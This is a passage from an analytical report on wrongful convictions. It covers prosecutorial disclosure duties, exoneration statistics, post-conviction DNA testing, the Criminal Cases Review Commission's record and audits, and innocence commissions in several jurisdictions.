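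The ruling did not establish that Glossip was innocent. The dissenting justices doubted that Sneed's psychiatric history would have mattered to jurors who already knew he was a murderer with a strong reason to lie. The majority reasoned that the case depended on Sneed's credibility, and that the jury would have trusted him less if it had learned he was lying under oath. The disagreement illustrates how hard it is to predict a jury's reaction to one more fact, even with a complete trial record.

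### The English duty

Under the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 and its code of practice, police in England and Wales must pursue all reasonable lines of inquiry, including those that point away from the suspect, and keep what they find. A disclosure officer lists the relevant material that the prosecution does not plan to use. The prosecutor must then disclose anything that might reasonably be considered capable of undermining the prosecution's case or assisting the defence. In the Crown Court, defendants must outline their defence, and the prosecutor then checks the material again.

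This test is better than Bagley's because the prosecutor does not have to predict the verdict. The taxi driver's call would clearly meet it. But the prosecutor has to rely on the disclosure officer to list the call and describe it properly. In 2017, the inspectorates for the police and the Crown Prosecution Service found that the lists were routinely poor, and that police rarely alerted prosecutors to material that could undermine a case. That December, the rape trial of a student, Liam Allan, collapsed after his lawyer received messages from the complainant's phone that police had held all along. The Attorney General's 2018 review found that police and prosecutors often treated disclosure as an administrative afterthought. The barrister Jonathan Fisher's 2025 review dealt largely with the volume of digital material, which has made the lists much harder to compile. Older failures can take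 longer to emerge, as the failure to disclose a photograph did in the Malkinson case.

### Concealed evidence in exoneration files

The study by Gross and colleagues, which the National Registry of Exonerations published in September 2020, covers the Registry's first 2,400 cases. The Registry's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) and the 2025 report, which Levy (2026) quotes in *April 29; National Registry*, give more recent figures.

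| Exonerations | Number | Any official misconduct | Evidence concealed from the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 2,400 in the Registry | 2,400 | 54% | 44% |
| Those in 2024, as first reported | 147 | 71% (104 cases) | 65% (95 cases) |
| Those in 2025, as first reported | 97 | 72% (70 cases) | 57% (55 cases) |

In the 2020 study, evidence was concealed in 61% of murder exonerations and 27% of child sexual abuse exonerations. *Declaration of Jessica Weinstock-Paredes* (Weinstock Paredes, 2023) gives a later figure of 63% for murder.

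Gross and colleagues examined 520 cases of concealed evidence and found prosecutors responsible in 73% and police in 33%, with some overlap. In Los Angeles, police excluded Eric Robinson as a suspect in a drive-by shooting within days of his arrest, and months before the trial a sergeant learned who the real gunman was. The police told neither the prosecutor nor the defence. A jury convicted Robinson of murder in 1994, and he was not exonerated until 2006.

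The most common kind of concealed evidence would have undermined a prosecution witness's credibility, for example by revealing a deal in return for testimony. Police or prosecutors had concealed evidence about another suspect in 12% of all exonerations and 20% of murder exonerations. The taxi driver's call would belong in this group.

These figures include more than Brady violations. Gross and colleagues counted concealed evidence whether or not it was material, and they included evidence that officials had concealed through neglect, such as by not reading their own files. That is a sensible way to study how often disclosure fails, but an appeal court would not have overturned every one of these convictions for nondisclosure.

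### What these shares cannot prove

Exonerations are a poor sample of wrongful convictions because the discovery of concealed evidence often leads to exoneration. Suppose officials concealed evidence in 200 of 1,000 wrongful convictions. If 30% of those 200 people are later exonerated, compared with 5% of the other 800, there will be 60 exonerations with concealed evidence and 40 without. Evidence would then have been concealed in 60% of the exonerations, compared with 20% of all the wrongful convictions.

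Exoneration files can also understate how often evidence is withheld, since well-hidden evidence may never be found. Steven Crawford's exoneration for a Pennsylvania murder began when two youths searching a dumpster found a detective's old briefcase. It held a copy of a laboratory report that contradicted the version the jury had heard.

The shares are an even weaker guide to convictions in general. Researchers would need to know how often prosecutors withhold similar evidence from guilty defendants, and no registry collects those cases. If it happens nearly as often as in exoneration cases, concealment is widespread but a poor sign that a particular conviction is wrong. Exonerations also come disproportionately from trial convictions, which made up 80% of the cases in the 2020 study but are only a small fraction of all American convictions. The higher rates for serious crimes may partly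 reflect closer scrutiny. Criminal Legal News' *New Report Shows More Than Half of Wrongful Convictions Involved Misconduct* reports that the study explains the high rate in death-penalty cases this way.

Trends are also hard to read. The average exoneration comes 11.6 years after the conviction, according to the National Registry of Exonerations (2022), so the latest files mostly reflect older practice. One corrupt officer can account for many exonerations, as a Houston narcotics officer did for 17 in 2024. The Registry also keeps finding cases it missed, and its count for 2024 had risen from 147 to 158 by its next annual report, according to *April 14* (2026). The fall in concealment from 65% to 57% is therefore not evidence that prosecutors are disclosing more.

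### Opening the whole file

Open-file discovery lets the defence see almost everything in the prosecution's file, which largely removes the prosecutor's judgment about what matters. Exceptions include the prosecution lawyers' working notes and information that could endanger a witness. North Carolina passed the first state law requiring full open-file discovery in 2004, according to NACDL's *Pursuing Discovery in Criminal Cases*.

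Texas acted after the exoneration of Michael Morton, whom a jury had convicted in 1987 of murdering his wife. The prosecutor, Ken Anderson, had concealed evidence that could have cleared Morton and led police to the real killer, who murdered another woman in 1988. Anderson eventually spent four days in jail. Gross and colleagues found that prosecutors faced any discipline in only 4% of exonerations involving prosecutorial misconduct.

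Under the Michael Morton Act, in force since 2014, Texas prosecutors must give the defence police reports and witness statements on request. They must also disclose anything that helps the defendant, even if the defence has not asked for it or it is not material. Before a plea or trial, both sides must acknowledge on the record what the prosecution has handed over. If evidence surfaces years later, a court can use that record to check whether the defence had it.

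The best available comparison is Turner and Redlich's survey of North Carolina and Virginia, a neighbouring state that then had much narrower disclosure rules. In 2014 and 2015, 192 prosecutors and 445 defence lawyers described what prosecutors disclosed before guilty pleas in felony cases. The table shows how many answered "always".

| Evidence | Prosecutors, Virginia | Prosecutors, North Carolina | Defence, Virginia | Defence, North Carolina |
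|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witness statements | 35% | 99% | 11% | 62% |
| Police reports | 44% | 99% | 28% | 89% |
| Evidence of innocence held by the prosecutor | 99% | 97% | 35% | 46% |
| Impeachment evidence held by the prosecutor | 97% | 89% | 14% | 19% |
| Either kind, held by another agency | 84% | 60% | 6% | 7% |

Open files clearly gave the defence more witness statements and police reports, but it is much less clear whether they gave it more evidence of innocence. Defence lawyers in North Carolina, which has open files, were more likely than those in Virginia to say they always received such evidence, but also more likely to say they never did (11% against 5%).

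The two sides probably had different evidence in mind. Turner and Redlich suggest that prosecutors were describing how they handle evidence they have recognised as helpful to the defence, while defence lawyers were including evidence that prosecutors had not recognised. Neither group could report on evidence it had never heard of, and that kind matters most in a case like Robinson's. The survey is also weak because fewer than one in six prosecutors in either state completed it, and Virginia's prosecutors were resisting a proposal to widen the disclosure rules at the time. Virginia has since widened them.

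An open file protects defendants only if it is complete. Lawyers in both states said that police often sent material late, and some thought open files made prosecutors complacent about looking for more. North Carolina's law covers the files of police and other investigating agencies as well as the prosecutor's, so it should require disclosure of the taxi driver's call, but only if someone wrote it down.

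Opponents fear that defendants will use the file to threaten witnesses or invent a story that fits the evidence. Turner and Redlich found little sign of danger to witnesses, and *Discovery*, a review of state rules, concludes that the risks are easily managed. Nobody has measured how many guilty people go free because they tailored their story to the file. The number would have to be substantial to outweigh the benefit, because disclosure, unlike a corroboration rule, does not raise the amount of evidence needed to convict. Disclosure also has administrative costs, such as the roughly $4.2 million North Carolina spent on an electronic discovery system between 2006 and 2011. In 2025 prosecutors tried to weaken the disclosure laws in Texas and New York. The Innocence Project, which campaigned against both attempts, reports that the Texas law survived and New York's remained largely intact.

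### Who can get a DNA test after conviction

Disclosure cannot help with evidence that nobody has tested. In 2009, the Supreme Court declined to recognise a general constitutional right to DNA testing after conviction, leaving the matter mainly to legislatures. Every state and the federal government now have statutes that allow some convicted people to apply for testing, though some cover only certain crimes or people still serving a sentence.

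An applicant must usually show that:

- the evidence still exists, and its custody records make tampering unlikely
- nobody has tested it before, or a newer method could reveal more
- the identity of the offender was in dispute
- a favourable result would cast enough doubt on the conviction

The last condition is the hardest to meet, and the standard varies. In Texas, applicants must show that they would probably not have been convicted if the jury had known of a favourable result. A judge deciding this can make the same mistake as a prosecutor applying Bagley. If Hallam asked for a test of the knife handle, the judge might reason that another man's DNA could have an innocent explanation, given the confession and the fingerprint. The judge could then refuse the test because of the same evidence that misled the jury, even though the test would expose the error. Since a laboratory test is a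 small burden compared with years of imprisonment, a court should need much less persuasion to order one than to overturn a conviction.

People who pleaded guilty face further barriers to DNA testing. Ohio's statute excludes them, and New York requires more of them than of people convicted at trial. Texas expressly lets them apply, and a judge there may not refuse just because a plea or confession seems to settle who committed the crime. Texas has the better rule, because innocent people do plead guilty. Kerry Max Cook, whom Texas juries had twice sentenced to death for murder, accepted a plea deal in 1999 that freed him for time served. Two months later, DNA from the victim's underwear matched another man. It took Cook another 25 years to clear his name. In Houston, more than 100 people who had pleaded guilty to possessing drugs were exonerated because the laboratory tested the samples after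 their pleas and found no illegal drugs.

Prisoners can also challenge the statutes themselves. In *Gutierrez v. Saenz* (2025), the Supreme Court allowed Ruben Gutierrez, who is on death row in Texas, to continue his lawsuit over the limits in the state's DNA testing law, but did not order a test.

### Evidence that no longer exists

A right to DNA testing cannot help a defendant if police have thrown the evidence away. A jury convicted Larry Youngblood of abducting and sexually assaulting a boy. Police had failed to refrigerate the boy's clothing, which spoiled the semen on it. In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), the Supreme Court held that losing potentially useful evidence does not violate the Constitution unless the defendant can show that police acted in bad faith. In 2000, a more sensitive DNA test on surviving evidence cleared Youngblood, and the profile later matched another man.

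Under Brady, prosecutors who hold a test result that clears the defendant must disclose it, and good faith does not excuse a failure to do so. But if police lose the sample before anyone tests it, the defendant has to prove bad faith, which is usually impossible because nobody knew what the sample would show. A 2004 federal law and many state laws now require officials to keep biological evidence in some cases, but they came too late for many prisoners. Sandra Hemme confessed to a 1980 murder in Missouri while she was a psychiatric patient. When the Innocence Project sought DNA tests for her, it found that nearly all the physical evidence was gone. She was cleared in 2024, after 43 years in prison, only because her lawyers found undisclosed evidence implicating a police officer.

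### Virginia's old case files

Virginia has unusually good evidence about old convictions because Mary Jane Burton, a laboratory analyst, taped leftover swabs and scraps of stained cloth into her case files from 1973 to 1988. The laboratory normally returned evidence to the police. In 2001, DNA tests on evidence from one of her files cleared Marvin Anderson, who had served 15 years for rape. Governor Mark Warner ordered tests on a sample of the old files in 2004. After those tests cleared two more men, he extended the testing to all the files with usable evidence.

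Researchers at the Urban Institute, a policy research organisation, analysed the results in 2012. DNA excluded the convicted person and supported a claim of innocence in about 5% of the homicide and sexual assault convictions. For sexual assault alone, the figure was 8% if cases with inconclusive testing are included and 15% if they are left out.

These percentages are more informative than the Registry's because nobody had selected the cases for signs of innocence. They are well above the 3% that Laudan assumed for violent crime, but may not apply to other crimes or recent convictions. Many of the cases predate DNA testing, which now clears many misidentified suspects before trial. A DNA exclusion also does not always prove innocence, since the DNA may come from someone other than the attacker.

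In 2010, a DNA test excluded Bennett Barbour, whom a Virginia court had convicted of rape in 1978. The state told the police and prosecutors, but Barbour learned the result only in 2012, from a volunteer lawyer.

### A national archive for England and Wales

In *Criminal appeals*, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, sought views until May 2025 on a National Forensic Archive Service that would take over the long-term storage of evidence used in trials. The commission planned to make final recommendations in 2026.

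A national archive would take over storage from individual police forces, which have other demands on their space and little reason to expect that an old conviction is wrong. It would help only with items it received, so the rules would need to cover untested samples and evidence the prosecution never used. Convicted people would also need a way to have the evidence tested. England has no equivalent of the American DNA statutes, and in 2014 the UK Supreme Court held that police need not provide evidence for new tests just because a convicted person asks. They should cooperate if there is a real prospect that testing will cast doubt on the conviction, but the police are the first to decide whether there is.

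## The Criminal Cases Review Commission: its record and the audits of it

Police in England can refuse to release old evidence to a convicted person, but they must give it to the Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC) if it asks. The CCRC is an independent public body that investigates claims of wrongful conviction in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, normally after an appeal has failed. It can send a case back to an appeal court but cannot overturn a conviction itself.

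### Origins and powers

Parliament created the CCRC after the courts took many years to correct some notorious wrongful convictions. The Guildford Four and the Birmingham Six went to prison in 1975 for IRA pub bombings they had not carried out, and the Court of Appeal did not quash their convictions until 1989 and 1991 respectively. At the time, a person who had lost an appeal had to persuade the Home Secretary, a government minister, to send the case back to court. According to the Law Commission, public outrage at these delays led to a Royal Commission and then to the Criminal Appeal Act 1995. The CCRC started work in 1997.

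The CCRC can require any public body to hand over material, and can ask a court to order a private one to do so. It can also take statements, commission expert reports and require the appointment of an investigating officer. In Hallam's case, it could obtain the police record of the taxi driver's call and have the knife handle tested.

CCRC staff do not always press hard for material, according to *Criminal Cases Review Commission casework* (2026), a report by HMCPSI, the inspectorate that normally examines the Crown Prosecution Service. Inspectors heard that the CCRC had sought a court order for private material only once in its history. When a public body fails to reply, CCRC policy is to send reminders, issue a warning after 40 working days and then possibly take legal action. None of the 60 files inspectors read contained a warning letter. Staff often sent another reminder email and marked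 the task complete, although the material had not arrived.

### From application to referral

Administrators first sort the applications. The CCRC's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) reports that 41% of applicants in 2025/26 had not used their ordinary right of appeal, and the CCRC can refer such cases only in exceptional circumstances. If someone has applied before, a caseworker checks whether there is anything new. The remaining cases get a full review, in which a team leader screens each case, a caseworker investigates it and drafts a recommendation, and a Commissioner makes the decision.

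A single Commissioner can refuse an application, but a referral needs the agreement of a committee of at least three. A referred case becomes a full appeal without the applicant needing the court's permission. Fewer than 7% of applicants in 2025/26 had a lawyer, so most depended on CCRC staff to notice arguments missing from their applications.

### The "real possibility" test

The CCRC may refer a conviction only if there is a "real possibility" that the appeal court would not uphold it. That possibility must normally arise from evidence or an argument that nobody raised at trial or on appeal. Judges have said that a real possibility is more than "an outside chance or a bare possibility" but can be less than a probability.

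The test requires the CCRC to predict what the Court of Appeal will decide. The court asks whether a conviction is "unsafe", which is different from asking whether the person is innocent. It also decides whether to admit new evidence, partly by considering whether the defence had a good reason for not using it at the trial. A caseworker reviewing Hallam's case would therefore have to ask whether the judges might admit the new DNA evidence and then doubt the conviction.

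One argument for a predictive test is that a hopeless referral doesn't help the applicant and delays other people's appeals. But the test can lead the CCRC to repeat the court's mistakes. If judges undervalue some kind of evidence and the CCRC therefore stops referring cases that depend on it, the judges will see few cases that might change their minds. A caseworker who began with the reasons for dismissing Hallam's appeal could be misled by the same evidence that misled the jury.

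The Law Commission reports that 34 of the 35 people and organisations that answered its question about the test thought it hindered the correction of miscarriages of justice. People unhappy with the test were probably more likely to respond, and their answers don't show how many cases the test has blocked.

The test allows for referrals that the Court of Appeal rejects, and such a referral can turn out to be justified. The CCRC referred the cases of Tom Hayes and Carlo Palombo, traders whom juries had convicted of conspiring to manipulate benchmark interest rates. The Court of Appeal dismissed both appeals, but the Supreme Court quashed the convictions in 2025.

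Five other traders applied to the CCRC that August. The CCRC concluded that their cases did not differ in any important way from those of Hayes and Palombo, and that misdirection of the jury and other legal errors had made the convictions unsafe. It referred all five cases to the Court of Appeal in January 2026. The court quashed the convictions on 7 October and thanked the CCRC for its work.

The CCRC succeeded in the traders' cases, taking about five months from application to referral. Its average review in 2025/26 lasted 46 weeks, not counting the wait before a caseworker received the case. But the Supreme Court had already settled the main legal question, so the outcome was unusually easy to predict. The cases therefore provide little evidence of how well the CCRC finds hidden factual errors. Quashing a conviction for a legal error also does not establish that the person was innocent.

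### What the referral and success rates leave out

The figures for the earlier period come from the Law Commission and those for 2025/26 from the CCRC.

| | 1997 to March 2024 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications received | 32,617 | 1,841 |
| Cases completed | 31,479 | 1,463 |
| Cases referred | 855 (2.7% of those completed) | 45 (3.1%) |
| Appeals decided | 833 | 28 |
| Appeals allowed | 590 (71%) | 22 (79%) |

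The 45 referrals in 2025/26 were 45% more than the year before and the third-highest annual total. Ten of them came from two legal issues, with five from the traders' cases and five about an indefinite prison sentence that Parliament abolished in 2012. Of the 22 successful appeals, seven changed only the sentence. The other 15 overturned convictions for offences ranging from murder to careless driving.

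The referral rate of about 3% is low partly because it includes many people who should have appealed first. The CCRC referred 6.8% of the cases that received a full review in 2025/26. Whether this rate is too low depends on how many of those applicants had been wrongly convicted, which nobody knows.

A high success rate among referred appeals doesn't prove that the CCRC demands more than a real possibility of success. Some people who responded to the Law Commission drew that inference, but the success rate is an average. Suppose the CCRC refers 60 strong cases, each with a 90% chance of success, and 40 borderline ones, each with a 40% chance. About 70 of the 100 appeals will succeed, even though the CCRC was willing to refer cases that would probably fail.

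Neither rate shows how many errors the CCRC misses. Suppose two review bodies each receive 1,000 applications and refer 30 of them, 21 successfully, and all 21 people were innocent. If the first body had 25 innocent applicants and the second had 100, the first missed 4 and the second missed 79, but their published records would be identical. The figures also leave out innocent people who never apply.

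A refused applicant can ask the High Court for a judicial review, but the court considers only whether the decision was unlawful, irrational or procedurally unfair. It does not investigate the original crime. The CCRC reports that 2025/26 was the sixth year in a row in which the court allowed none of these challenges to proceed. That may mean the CCRC's decisions are lawful, but an innocent person can still remain in prison after a lawful refusal.

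### Andrew Malkinson's three applications

In July 2003, a man strangled a woman until she lost consciousness and raped her in Salford, near Manchester. Two weeks later, police arrested Andrew Malkinson because he supposedly resembled the description of the attacker. The woman picked him out at an identification parade, and two other witnesses said he had been nearby. Malkinson said they had the wrong man. In February 2004, a jury convicted him, relying heavily on these three witnesses.

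The three witnesses' agreement was weaker evidence than it could look. Police had picked Malkinson as a suspect because he seemed to match the description, which makes even a fair identification parade less reliable. The prosecution also did not disclose either a photograph that undermined the victim's identification or the other two witnesses' convictions for dishonesty, so the jury could not take them into account.

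Malkinson received a life sentence with a minimum term of just over six years and served 17 years. His case went through the appeal system as follows.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2006 | The Court of Appeal dismisses his appeal |
| 2007 | A test finds DNA on the victim's top, in a place linked to the attack, that came from neither Malkinson nor her boyfriend |
| 2009 | He applies to the CCRC |
| 2012 | The CCRC refuses to refer the case |
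| 2018 | He applies again |
| 2020 | The CCRC refuses again, and he leaves prison in December |
| 2021 | He applies a third time |
| January 2023 | The CCRC refers the case after new DNA evidence points to another man |
| July 2023 | The Court of Appeal quashes his convictions |
| April 2026 | A court convicts the other man |

The 2007 result was valuable because it did not depend on anyone's memory of a face. It gave the CCRC a strong reason to investigate, though it did not prove Malkinson's innocence. The CCRC had the power to get the full police file and order more tests.

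The CCRC later asked a barrister, Chris Henley, to examine how it had handled the case. Henley concluded in 2024 that the CCRC should have referred the case earlier. During the first two applications, staff had failed to obtain the complete police file or commission further forensic work. They had also concentrated too much on the Court of Appeal's reasons for dismissing the 2006 appeal, although the court did not have the DNA evidence at the time.

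A predictive test encourages this kind of mistake by directing the CCRC's attention to what the court thinks. But Henley found that the CCRC should have referred the case earlier even under the existing test. Malkinson's case is therefore stronger evidence that the CCRC investigated poorly and applied the test poorly than that the test itself is flawed.

### A warning the CCRC had already received

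The CCRC had made a similar mistake in an earlier DNA case, that of Victor Nealon, which it referred only after he had reapplied twice. Henley asked for a list of the cases that staff had re-examined in response. The CCRC found no sign of such a review in its records and concluded that nobody had carried one out.

In May 2025, the House of Commons Justice Committee said that the CCRC's leadership had shown "a remarkable inability to learn from its own mistakes". The committee also doubted that the organisation's structure was working properly. The chair, Helen Pitcher, had resigned in January after an independent panel found that the CCRC had failed Malkinson. The chief executive, Karen Kneller, resigned in July.

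Staff must now explain in writing any decision not to obtain the police file, and they receive annual DNA training. The CCRC has also begun to re-examine old applications from people convicted of rape or murder before 2016. It set aside cases in which nobody disputed who committed the act, leaving 2,553 to check for possible forensic tests. By March 2026, staff had assessed 728, and 69 had led to further enquiries. Three had produced new forensic evidence, some of which supported the original conviction.

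This programme could provide the best available measure of errors the CCRC has missed, because it can produce evidence that was not in the original file. Like Virginia's tests of old swabs, it does not require anyone to show first that a particular conviction looks doubtful. The programme will take several more years, and it is too early to calculate an error rate. Even when it is finished, it will reveal little about cases with no biological evidence, including many that depend on a confession or a disputed account of consent.

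### The 2026 inspection

Vera Baird, a former Solicitor General, became interim chair of the CCRC in June 2025. She was surprised to learn that no outside body had inspected its casework in almost 30 years, and invited HMCPSI to do so. The inspectors examined 60 files and reported in July 2026 that the caseworkers had reached the right recommendation in every one. They also made 34 recommendations for improvement.

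HMCPSI selected the files at random from the CCRC's six casework teams, while aiming for a representative mix of case categories. All but one had closed in 2025. The sample left out Northern Ireland. It also contained none of the most complex cases, because none of those had finished during the period.

A sample of 60 can miss a fairly common problem. If 5% of all recommendations were wrong, a random sample of 60 would still have about a 5% chance of containing no errors (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). The inspection is therefore good evidence against an error rate of 10% or 20%, but not against one of 3% or 4%.

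Far fewer cases were relevant to missed wrongful convictions. Four of the 60 applications were ineligible. Caseworkers recommended referral in seven, nearly four times the CCRC's usual referral rate, and an appeal court would test those cases anyway. In the other 49, they recommended against referral, but only about 22 of those recommendations followed a full review. Finding no errors in 22 cases is compatible, by the same standard, with an error rate of almost 13%. The CCRC closed about 620 fully reviewed cases without a referral in 2025/26, so this sample alone could not rule out nearly 80 mistaken refusals a year, though the true number may be far lower.

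The inspectors judged recommendations mainly from the CCRC's own files, a more basic problem that a larger sample would not solve. They did not reinvestigate the crimes, and their remit excluded the CCRC's investigation functions and the decisions of its Commissioners. A refusal may look correct on the file because nobody has found the evidence that would show it was wrong.

The inspectors found that in 6 of the 29 cases that received a full review, the team leader had missed a reasonable line of enquiry at the screening stage. In 6 of the 29, the caseworker later failed to identify a further line that should have been pursued. HMCPSI generally counted an enquiry as reasonable if it could affect whether the case met the test for referral. Unless someone eventually made those enquiries, it is hard to see how the inspectors could be sure that every recommendation was right.

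In 4 of 12 repeat applications, the caseworker had not considered whether changes in science, medicine or the law justified another look. In one of the 12, the caseworker unreasonably decided there was nothing new to review, and a senior colleague had to send the case for a full review. That correction is reassuring, but the CCRC had no regular system for catching such mistakes.

### Checks that did not test the reasoning

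The CCRC had many internal checks, but most measured whether staff had completed a task on time. A quality team examined about 13 closed cases a month, checking whether the analysis was clear but not whether it was correct. The team's members had no legal or casework expertise and said so.

Managers were supposed to scrutinise any review that had lasted ten months. They did not do so in 7 of 18 eligible cases, and 8 of the 11 checks they carried out were ineffective. The CCRC also had a formal process for asking a colleague to challenge a caseworker's reasoning, but the inspectors heard of only one use, several years earlier. Nobody routinely checked the legal research that interns supplied to caseworkers.

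Caseworkers normally sent their draft decisions straight to a Commissioner. Of 56 drafts, four had serious flaws, such as the wrong case law or missing facts. Commissioners corrected three of them. In the fourth, the caseworker had misunderstood the order of events from the beginning, and the Commissioner did not notice.

A Commissioner who reads a caseworker's summary is not a fully independent check, because an error in the summary can mislead the Commissioner too. Commissioners can open the full file, but the summary influences what they look for. The CCRC could test its decisions better by giving a sample of refused cases to a second caseworker who did not know the first one's conclusion. HMCPSI recommended more checks on the quality of reasoning, but not this kind of blind review.

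### Too many enquiries or too few?

HMCPSI's inspectors thought that CCRC staff often investigated too much. In one case, a man convicted of rape had applied to the CCRC. The police had since arrested another suspect, and the complainant had admitted that significant parts of her evidence at the first trial were wrong. The inspectors concluded that the CCRC already had enough to refer the case, but the caseworker went on to collect and analyse records about her history. When the CCRC finally referred the conviction, prosecutors did not oppose the appeal.

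Only 49% of the Commission's full reviews in 2025/26 finished within 12 months of the application, against a target of 70%. Such delays can keep innocent people in prison, so HMCPSI proposed a faster way to refuse applications when a team leader can see at the screening stage that they will not succeed.

Henley, by contrast, had criticised the CCRC for investigating too little. Both criticisms can be right, because the value of another enquiry depends on which decision it might change. More work on a case that is already strong enough to refer mostly adds delay, but missing an enquiry before a refusal may keep an innocent person in prison for years. A fast route to refusal is reasonable for applications that raise nothing to investigate, but it would be dangerous if team leaders used it whenever the original evidence looked overwhelming, because Malkinson's case presumably looked hopeless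 both times the CCRC rejected it.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the inspectorate. HMCPSI mainly assesses prosecutors, so its staff may share prosecutors' assumptions about what makes a conviction secure. The CCRC invited the inspection, paid for it and discussed its scope beforehand. Baird had also supervised the inspectorate as Solicitor General, though before its current staff worked there. The severity of the report suggests that none of this made the inspectors timid. More importantly, they applied the "real possibility" test themselves, so they would have counted a refusal as correct even if a better test would have led to a referral.

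### Proposals and unfinished reviews

In February 2025, the Law Commission provisionally proposed replacing the "real possibility" test with one that does not involve predicting the court's decision. The CCRC might instead ask whether a conviction may be unsafe, whether a miscarriage of justice may have occurred, whether there are arguable grounds of appeal, or whether a referral would be in the interests of justice.

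Such a test would let the CCRC form its own view of the evidence. But if the Court of Appeal did not change its approach, many of the additional referrals might fail. The Law Commission also proposed that when the court admits new evidence that could have led the jury to acquit, it should order a retrial unless one is impossible or impracticable. This would give the decision to a new jury, but it would also help some guilty people, particularly when witnesses have died or forgotten what they saw and a retrial can't take place.

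Other proposals would let the CCRC act on a pattern of errors without waiting for each person to apply. Hundreds of people who ran or worked in post offices were prosecuted because faulty accounting software, Horizon, showed money missing from their branches. In 2024, Parliament passed a law that quashed most of these convictions. The Law Commission suggested that the CCRC should normally lead the review when evidence of such a widespread problem emerges. Derek Ridgewell, a corrupt police officer, went to prison in 1980, but nobody referred the convictions of the people he had framed until 2018, after one of them learned of his history by chance and applied to the CCRC. The Law Commission also suggested regular independent inspection of the CCRC.

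The Law Commission planned to make its final recommendations in 2026, and in July the CCRC was still waiting for them. Baird was also conducting a wider review of the CCRC at the Lord Chancellor's request. She wrote on 8 July that she hoped to submit it by Parliament's summer recess, and the CCRC postponed its next long-term plan until it knew the results. Her term as interim chair runs until 8 December 2026. A separate government inquiry under Judge Sarah Munro, which was still under way when the Law Commission published its proposals, is examining what the police, prosecutors and the CCRC did in Malkinson's case.

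## Innocence commissions elsewhere and prosecutors' conviction integrity units

England's review commission can refer a conviction only if it thinks an appeal court might overturn it. Scotland, Norway, New Zealand and North Carolina have commissions that apply other tests, and Canada is setting one up. Most other American states have no commission, so a prisoner there may have to ask for a review from the conviction integrity unit of the prosecutor's office that won the conviction.

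### Five commissions compared

The North Carolina figures come from the North Carolina Innocence Inquiry Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the Scottish figures from the Scottish Criminal Cases Review Commission's *Business Plan 2026-27* (2026), and the Norwegian figures from the annual report of Norway's commission, Gjenopptakelseskommisjonen (*Årsrapport 2025*).

| Commission | What it must find | Who decides what happens next | Powers | Record |
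|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina | Enough new evidence of factual innocence to merit a hearing before judges | A panel of three judges | Can subpoena records, question witnesses under oath and search for evidence | 2025: 236 claims, 1 person cleared by a panel. Since 2007: 4,296 claims, 17 cases sent to judges, 16 people exonerated |
| Scotland | A miscarriage of justice may have occurred, and a referral is in the interests of justice | The High Court, on appeal | Can obtain documents, statements and expert opinion | 2025-26: 240 applications, 5 referrals, 1 successful appeal. Since 1999: 3,716 applications, 169 referrals, 100 successful appeals |
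| Norway | Usually, new evidence that seems likely to lead to an acquittal or a much lighter sentence | The commission reopens the case, and a court retries it | Can gather information in any way it sees fit and appoint experts | 2025: 301 judgments challenged, 89 reopened. Since 2004: 4,166 challenged, 711 reopened |
| New Zealand | A referral is in the interests of justice | An appeal court | Can require people to supply information | Began work in 2020 |
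| Canada | A miscarriage of justice may have occurred, and a remedy is in the interests of justice | The commission can order a new trial or send the case to an appeal court | Can summon witnesses and require documents | Had not begun work by January 2026 |

The commissions in Norway, Scotland and North Carolina count different things, so Norway's much higher rate does not necessarily mean it is more generous. Norway has reopened 19% of the cases it has closed, Scotland has referred 4.6%, and North Carolina has sent fewer than one claim in 200 to a panel of judges.

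Norway's commission counts judgments, and one person can challenge several. In 2025, 73 of the 89 reopened judgments came from 23 applications. In all 23, a later expert report had raised doubts about the convicted person's mental state at the time of the crime. Someone in that position may well have done the act but should have received a lighter sentence or no punishment. Norway's Director of Public Prosecutions made 11 of the 23 applications on behalf of the people convicted. Without the 73 judgments, the share of cases reopened among those decided on their merits falls from 31% to 7.5%.

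The year 2025 was not unusual. The Norwegian Criminal Cases Review Commission's *Annual Report 2021* lists 82 reopened judgments, of which 46 concerned the country's welfare agency, 31 the convicted person's mental state, 2 the Refugee Convention and only 3 anything else.

Scotland's totals include appeals against sentence. According to the Scottish Criminal Cases Review Commission's *Key Case Statistics*, which run to March 2025, the High Court had allowed 48 of the 55 sentence appeals it decided (87%) but only 48 of the 91 conviction appeals (53%). The commission's overall success rate of about 65% therefore overstates how often it persuades the court that a conviction was wrong.

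North Carolina's commission considers only claims of innocence, so its 16 exonerations are the closest figure in this section to a count of innocent people cleared. That figure is slightly uncertain because the detailed breakdown in the same report adds up to 17. The report also gives two different totals for closed cases, 3,770 and 4,254.

### Proving innocence in North Carolina

North Carolina's innocence commission includes a judge, a prosecutor, a defence lawyer, a sheriff and a victims' advocate. After staff investigate a claim, the commissioners hold a hearing and vote on whether the evidence of innocence deserves judicial review. If they vote yes, the case goes to three judges. To succeed, the applicant must prove innocence to all three by clear and convincing evidence.

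This reverses the burden of proof that applies at a criminal trial. A jury that heard about another man's DNA on the knife should acquit Hallam if it had a reasonable doubt. A panel that thought he was probably innocent, but was still troubled by the confession, would have to leave the conviction in place.

The strict test makes it unlikely that the process will free a guilty person, and anyone who passes it is declared innocent, which does not happen after a successful appeal in England or Scotland. However, it also excludes innocent people who can show that the case against them has collapsed but can't prove what really happened.

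The outcome of a claim can depend heavily on the question that judges have to answer. In one case, the commission referred the claims of Christopher Bryant, Jermal Tolliver, Nathan Cauthen and Rayshawn Banner in 2020, and a panel of judges rejected them in 2022. The men then filed an ordinary motion for relief, based partly on the commission's investigation and partly on procedural issues that the commission does not consider. A judge granted the motion and dismissed the charges in September 2025. The state's appeal court was still reviewing that ruling in January 2026.

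Prosecutors also keep some control over the outcome. In three of the cases sent forward, they offered the applicants release on time served in return for an Alford plea, in which a defendant accepts a conviction while still claiming innocence. The pleas left the panel with nothing to decide. They got the four people involved out of prison quickly but, like Joseph Buffey's deal in West Virginia, left them officially guilty.

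The commission has had its best results when it searched for evidence itself. In 30 cases it has found files or physical evidence that other agencies had declared missing, lost or destroyed. In some of these cases, a court had already ordered a search and formally concluded that the evidence was missing. In 80% of the cases that ended in exoneration, officials had said that evidence no longer existed. If the commission had accepted their word, most of the people it has cleared would probably still be convicted. This makes the CCRC's failure to pursue missing material look more serious.

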